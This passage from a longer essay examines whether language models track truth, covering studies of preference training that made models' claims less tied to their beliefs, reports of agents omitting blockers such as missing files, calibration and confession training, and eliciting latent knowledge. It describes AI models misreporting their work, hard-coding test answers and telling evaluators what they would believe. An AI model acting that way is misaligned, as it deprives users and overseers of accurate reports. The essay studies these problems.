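The association between what the models knew and what they claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Liang and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers, and these beliefs changed less than the claims did. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

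To measure this, they define a Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between a model's probability that a statement is true and whether the model asserts it. An honest model has an r near 1 and a consistent liar has an r near −1, so both have an index near 0. The index is near 1 when a model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. It says nothing about whether the beliefs are accurate. A model that sincerely repeats a popular misconception has a low score.

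The table illustrates what a reward for immediate user satisfaction can do. It is not an estimate of how commercial chatbots behave, because the researchers trained these models specifically for that reward and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. After training, the assistant was still less likely to claim a feature when its information showed that the product lacked it than when it had no information about the feature.

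Both studies also depend on the neutral question revealing what the model believes. If training had corrupted the answers to neutral questions as well, the two answers would match, and neither test would detect the problem.

People can mislead without stating anything false. *The MASK Benchmark* tests only false statements, so it leaves out such cases. They matter for newer models that carry out long tasks and then report on their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception".

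Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests the models could often have reported the obstacle but by default did not. Rewarding work that looks finished would encourage such omissions, because a grader who never learns about the missing file can't mark the work down for it. But OpenAI's results don't establish that this was the cause, and the models may sometimes have lost track of the obstacle before they wrote their reports.

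### The argument from indifference

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in 2024 that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, including the true parts. They object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. On their view, the same process produces both true and false sentences, and its purpose is to produce text that resembles what a person would write.

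"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to say what is true. If it has some, they come from its function, which is to imitate human writing, so they still don't include conveying the truth. The paper is more tentative about hard bullshit, because that depends on whether a program can intend to pass itself off as an ordinary speaker.

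They anticipate the objection that a good imitator of human writing will often be accurate. They reply that human bullshitters are often accurate too, and that a politician who says whatever pleases an audience may say many true things without caring whether they are true.

The first half of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument, about intentions, establishes less than it seems to, because a radio-controlled clock has no intentions either but still corrects its hands. They could answer that people design such clocks to show the right time, whereas they design language models to write convincingly. That answer relies on the second half of the argument, about function, which is therefore the more important half.

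The argument that AI systems can't hold truth as a norm because training rewards something else is weaker against current systems than against models trained only to predict text. Developers also train these systems on proofs and programs that a computer can check, where a wrong answer gets no reward, however convincing the text. Even for text prediction, the argument relies on inferring what the trained system does from what training rewarded, a step Millière and Buckner warn against.

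Liang and colleagues disagree with the view in another way. They treat indifference as a matter of degree and measure it from a system's effective beliefs and aims, whatever its designers intended. In their experiment, Llama 3's claims depended fairly strongly on what it knew before the preference training, and much less afterwards. If the system had been completely indifferent from the start, its claims would not have depended on what it knew even before that training. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept the measurements and still say that the model does not care about truth. Both sides would then agree that its claims can follow the facts to different degrees, and the dispute would be about whether it holds truth as a norm.

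### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection didn't reward true beliefs as such either. It favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, which may sometimes have meant fleeing harmless noises or overestimating one's popularity. Yet people have accurate beliefs about most of their everyday surroundings, and a historian can care about getting a canal's date right even though it has no bearing on her survival. A process that rewards something other than truth can therefore produce creatures whose beliefs are mostly accurate, and even ones that hold truth as a norm.

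The fact that training rewarded a proxy therefore does not show that a model cannot track truth. That conclusion also requires an explanation of how the particular reward leads away from truth. Sometimes there is one. Log loss rewards repeating a misconception that most writers share, accuracy scores reward guessing an unlisted birthday, and customers may reward a false claim about a product. But there is no comparable reason to expect training on checked arithmetic to reward a wrong answer to 347 × 28, provided that the answer key is right.

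But the comparison does not show that models track truth, let alone that they hold it as a norm. It assumes that people succeeded in tracking truth, and whether language models do is what is in dispute. The rewards also respond differently to error. An animal that is wrong about where the water is goes thirsty even if the whole herd agrees with it. If writers or raters all share a mistake, a model that repeats it gets a better score. People face social rewards too, and may do very well by agreeing with their neighbours' errors, but they still have to find water.

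Evolution only partly explains why people value truth. Each person spends years handling objects and being corrected by others, and many learn practices such as checking records, cross-examining witnesses and repeating experiments. Natural selection gave people the capacity to learn these things, but much of the norm may come from upbringing and institutions. A language model learns from text that those practices produced, including many examples of people admitting mistakes. It could pick up the norm from these examples, or learn only how people write when they admit mistakes.

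Preference training also differs from natural selection in that it grades words directly. A courtier may praise the king's plan of attack while privately keeping an accurate estimate of the enemy's numbers, because he will need it if he has to flee. A chatbot that only talks has few other uses for an accurate belief, so less would be lost if training distorted the belief along with the words. A coding agent is closer to the courtier. It may win approval by reporting that a missing file was there, but it still needs an accurate belief about the file to write a program that works.

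## Training for accuracy and its limits

Developers can bring reward closer to truth by changing what they reward. For example, a coding agent that reports a missing file as present may satisfy a customer, but it will fail a test that tries to open the file. How closely reward matches truth depends on whether a person or program can check the answers.

### Rewards that a program can check

Training for accuracy works best when answers can be formally proved. Suppose a model has to find the smallest number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two very large matrices. If its reward depends on the proof checker Lean, the model is rewarded only for a number it can prove. A reward based on expert opinion would instead favour the number most researchers expect, even if they are wrong.

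Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, though, and that statement may not match what people meant. For example, a proof that no algorithm uses fewer operations depends on how "algorithm" is defined. If the definition accidentally left out some legitimate algorithms, the proof could be correct but the theorem would be weaker than its English summary. Somebody has to read the definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

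Tests of computer code leave more room for error. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try 1868, 1869 and 1872. A program that lists those three answers passes. So does a program that counts every fourth year as a leap year, although it gets 1900 wrong. More tests would catch both, but unlike a proof, they could never cover every possible input to a program. If the tests are weak enough, training may teach a model to work out what they check instead of what the task requires.

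### Rewards for accurate confidence

Marking answers right or wrong also ignores how sure the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual mark. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. If the model reports q = p, its average reward works out at p², and any other report earns less. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 with an honest confidence of 0.2, and −0.6 if the model claims to be certain. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

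The mark for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With log loss, the rule used in pretraining, a deliberately wrong answer could still score better than an honest attempt, even with the mark for correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right, reported with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

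Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a lower calibration error is better.

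| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, new sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model more accurate on similar questions but left its confidence useless for finding its errors. Adding the Brier term largely fixed this and reduced accuracy only slightly. Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects, but the model's Brier score there was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50% confidence. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them tended to add up to more than 1.

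Telling a model to think about its uncertainty did much less. Damani and colleagues had the model with right-or-wrong training analyze its doubts in writing before stating its confidence, and its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, instead based the confidence they trained a model to report on how consistently it answered. They asked the model each training question ten times and recorded how many answers agreed with the most common one. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure. On school arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. On three benchmarks from new subjects, AUROC rose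 by only 0.05 on average. Calibration improved on the medical and legal questions, but on questions about common misconceptions the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

When Steyvers and colleagues left out the answer key and trained GPT-4.1-mini to report the raw level of agreement among its answers, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones just as well but was less well calibrated. The model had apparently learned to report how consistently it would answer, which is close to what Koriat thinks people do when they feel sure. This catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. But a model that answers 1859 all ten times learns to state the accuracy of its unanimous answers in general, which is likely to be high even if 1859 is wrong.

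The gains also did not carry over between rating single answers and choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks together gave GPT-4.1-mini broader gains on new subjects, but it left Llama 3.1 70B worse at choosing than training on choosing alone did.

### Teaching a model to update

A model could report its confidence well and still revise its beliefs badly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise their beliefs. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learned which one the traveller preferred. It had to infer how the traveller weighed price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule to all 624 possible sets of preferences predicted 58% of the traveller's choices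 among new flights after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B predicted 37% after one round and 37% after five, when guessing would give 33%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of Gemma. One learned from an oracle that always recommended the flight the traveller would choose, and the other learned from the Bayesian program, including its wrong recommendations in the early rounds. After five rounds, the oracle-trained version was right 61% of the time and the Bayesian-trained version 76%. The Bayesian-trained version also did better on tasks it had not trained on, scoring 66% against 53% for hotels and 73% against 61% for online shopping.

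The Bayesian program, which was sometimes wrong, worked better as a teacher than one that was always right. After one round, the evidence often does not determine which flight the traveller will choose, so a model trained to name that flight anyway has to produce an answer it cannot work out. The Bayesian program's guesses reflect what the evidence supports. The result fits the philosophers' distinction between the truth norm and norms of evidence, since rewarding true answers one by one was not the best way to teach a model to reach them.

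Behaving like a Bayesian does not prove that a model has beliefs and acts on them. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) built activation patterns that stood for particular preferences, such as a strong liking for cheap flights, and blended them into the activations of the same Gemma models. If a model used its beliefs about the traveller, its recommendation should have changed exactly when the new preference favoured a different flight. The Bayesian version behaved as predicted 77% of the time and the oracle version 52%, where chance is 50%.

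Yet the oracle version did have useful information about the traveller, but it made little use of it when recommending flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues read the model's beliefs with a probe and used them to calculate the best flight. The result matched the Bayesian program's choice 78% of the time, compared with only 69% for the model's own recommendations.

These were small models, and the intervention had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens to have any effect. The task also didn't test a conflict that matters for truth, between being accurate and pleasing the user, because the fact to be learned was what the user wanted.

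### Confessions

A model sometimes has information about a fault in its work that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5 Thinking further. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which training rewards only for honesty.

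Members of the team, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can report their own misconduct and keep what they gained from it. A model that hard-codes the answers to three leap-year tests keeps its reward for passing them and earns another for admitting that it hard-coded the answers. If admitting this meant losing the first reward, training would encourage the model to stay silent.

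The team argues that a reward for honesty alone is harder to exploit than an ordinary reward for the task. That is plausible when the evidence is visible, as in the leap-year program, where anyone who opens the code can see the three listed answers. It is less plausible when a shortcut leaves no trace and the grader has to rely on the model's own account. A confession is also limited to what the model has some sign of. A model that has firmly stored 1859 as the opening date of the Suez Canal, instead of 1869, has no sign of an error to report.

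The truth norm also requires correcting an error, not just admitting it. A historian who finds a false date in her proofs strikes it out rather than leaving it in and mentioning it in a separate letter. Confession training deliberately separates the report from the work, so it rewards a model for noticing and reporting errors but not for correcting them. Developers could use the confessions to find bad answers and train against them, but confessing would then lead to a penalty, which would restore the model's incentive to hide errors.

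### When the grader is wrong

All of this training depends on a judgement about which answers are right. Even with an answer key, that judgement can be wrong. Damani and colleagues required an exact match in their question-answering experiment, so "November 1869" would be marked wrong if the key had "1869". The reward therefore pushed the model's confidence towards the probability that its answer matched the key, which is usually close to the probability that the answer was right.

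With human graders the two can be far apart. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to a degree of 0.9, but graders accept it only 40% of the time because it contradicts a popular misconception. If the Brier penalty depends on their verdict, the average penalty for reporting q is

0.4(1 − q)² + 0.6q².

If graders accept a claim with probability 0.4, a model that reports confidence q in the claim has an expected Brier penalty of 0.4(1 − q)² + 0.6q². This penalty is lowest at q = 0.4, where it is 0.24, and rises to 0.49 at q = 0.9. The scoring rule is proper, but it scores the model's confidence against whether graders accept the claim, not whether the claim is true.

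Under the combined reward, the model would do better still by changing its answer. If the graders accept the denial whenever they reject the true claim, the best average reward is 0.4², or 0.16, for the true claim and 0.6², or 0.36, for its denial. Training would therefore favour stating the falsehood with 60% confidence, and the model would be perfectly calibrated against the graders' verdicts.

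Random grading mistakes do less harm than shared misconceptions. If a grader gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, she will accept claims that are 90% likely to be true 82% of the time, and claims that are 10% likely 18% of the time. A model trained on her verdicts would report probabilities too close to 50%, but it would still rank the claims correctly, and someone who knew her error rate could correct the probabilities. A shared misconception can be corrected this way only if one knows which claims it affects.

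### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model that reports 0.4 may still have a credence of 0.9. It may even need that credence to predict the graders well, because some of them will have seen the same evidence. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised the problem of eliciting such hidden beliefs in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They wanted a way to train a system to report what it knows, however training has shaped its internal workings. But a reporter that says what is true, as far as it can tell, can earn the same reward as what they call a human simulator, which says what a human evaluator would believe.

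Friedl and colleagues give an example in which a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label in training is right, because the engineer can spot all the faults in that code. When the model later meets a fault too subtle for the engineer, it will call the code faulty if it has learned to recognise faults, but correct if it has learned to predict the engineer's verdict. Either way, it would have scored perfectly in training.

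The general proof about such cases represents the world as a set of variables joined by arrows of cause and effect. The system sees some variables and infers others, and the evaluator's feedback can depend only on what the evaluator sees. An answer counts as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, and a system counts as robustly capable if it does as well as possible at its goal however the circumstances change. The proof assumes that the system is never wrong about what it observes, that its answers affect nothing except its reward, and that it divides the world into the same variables as its developers. The last assumption is optimistic, since an advanced system might think in terms for which people have no words.

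Under these assumptions, if a sufficiently capable system's observations settle a question, it is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will tell her what she would believe. The main theorem covers the case in which she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may then produce one that tells her what she would believe instead of one that reports honestly.

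Suppose one system aims to give the true answer and another aims to give the answer its evaluator would give. If the evaluator is right about every training question, both systems give the same answers and get full marks. When she is wrong about a question outside training, the second system repeats her mistake. A training method that doesn't favour either goal gives no reason to rule out the second system in advance.

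The theorem shows that training can go wrong but doesn't give the probability that it will. By a similar argument, a teacher's exam cannot prove whether a pupil has learned history or only the teacher's opinions, yet many pupils do learn history. Real training methods also find some solutions more easily than others, though it is hard to say which reporter this favours. A simulator has to represent the evaluator's errors as well as many of the facts, which seems to make it more complicated. But pretrained language models are already good at predicting what people would write, including their errors, so they may need little further training to simulate an evaluator.

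Developers can also try to make training distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that predicts the evaluator's judgments, for example by extending what the evaluator can check. Astronomers first inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Developers could similarly plant bugs that the engineer would miss and reward the model for finding them. This would penalise a model that predicts the engineer's judgments, but it would not rule out one that predicts the developers' judgments. Friedl and colleagues also doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

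Another way around the theorem is to use feedback from inside the model, since the theorem concerns methods that use only behaviour. If a truth probe could read the model's belief, training could reward answers that match it. But probes have trouble distinguishing truth from common opinion, which is the distinction at issue. Training might also change the activations until the probe gave the desired reading, without making the answers more honest.

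Better incentives alone would not be enough to make a chatbot honest. A well-designed auction can get people to reveal what a painting is worth to them without changing what they want, because the winner receives the painting. A chatbot usually gets no reward for an honest answer after training, so its honesty then depends on how training has changed it.

### Truth as a written principle

Developers also state the norm in words. Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to convey as much confidence as it has and no more, and OpenAI asks models in its Model Spec to express uncertainty where it is relevant and to seek the truth together with the user. Unlike a set of marked answers, a rule of this kind also applies to questions that no grader has seen. A model trained on thousands of discussions of evidence and error can draw on them to work out what the rule means for those questions.

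What a model learns from a document that states a norm depends on how developers use the document. Training the model to predict the document teaches it what the norm is. Training it on replies written or selected to follow the norm teaches it how such replies read. Developers can also have another model grade replies against the document. The grader can detect whether a reply contains "I'm fairly sure", but it needs an accurate estimate of how likely the answer is to be true to tell whether "fairly" is the right word. Otherwise, it can only reward doubt that sounds appropriate. A reward based on a written principle therefore depends on a fallible grader, as any other reward does.

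A model can learn to sound self-critical without really examining its answers. Liu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models reflected on their errors and reinforced them. In a milder case, from Damani and colleagues' experiment, analyzing doubts barely improved calibration.

Someone can learn a norm through praise or instruction and still come to hold it. A child may first admit mistakes because her parents praise her for it, and years later correct an error that nobody else would have found. The same could in principle happen to a model, so its training history alone cannot show whether it holds truth as a norm.

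For many purposes, this question may not need to be settled. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) holds that an AI system can produce justified outputs by reliably tracking the truth, even if it has no understanding of truth. This standard of regulation is sensible for a system that people have tested on the kind of question they want to ask. On questions nobody can check, the system's reliability is in doubt, and it matters whether the system is following the truth or something that used to coincide with it.

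Comparing a model's hedges with its errors would help to show whether it is regulated for truth or has learned only to sound calibrated. A model regulated for truth should hedge more on subjects where it is more often wrong, including dull ones where nobody expects it to. If it has learned only to sound calibrated, it should hedge where careful writers usually do, such as in medicine or politics, and whenever a user seems doubtful. Counting the hedges alone would not distinguish the two.

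When a system corrects an error, it should also correct the claims that depend on it. Suppose a chatbot has written a timeline that puts the opening of the canal in 1859, and the user has praised it. While looking up something else, the chatbot comes across the date 1869. A system that only apologizes when someone complains has no cue to change anything. One that corrects itself because it was wrong should change the date, then fix the entry that has a ship sailing through the canal in 1862, and tell the user, even though the user was happy with the timeline. The test is better if the model has no sign that it is being tested, and better still if researchers can change the belief directly, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, and check whether the rest of the timeline changes to match.

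The most direct test would put the mistake in the principles themselves. Suppose the document instructing a model to seek the truth includes an example that wrongly gives 1859 as the year a canal opened, and graders accepted that date during training. A model that treats the document as the final authority will repeat the date and may cite the document in support. If truth is its standard, it should use the evidence it has to correct the document. Researchers would have to leave such corrections out of the training examples, because otherwise the model could have learned to make them for the graders' approval.
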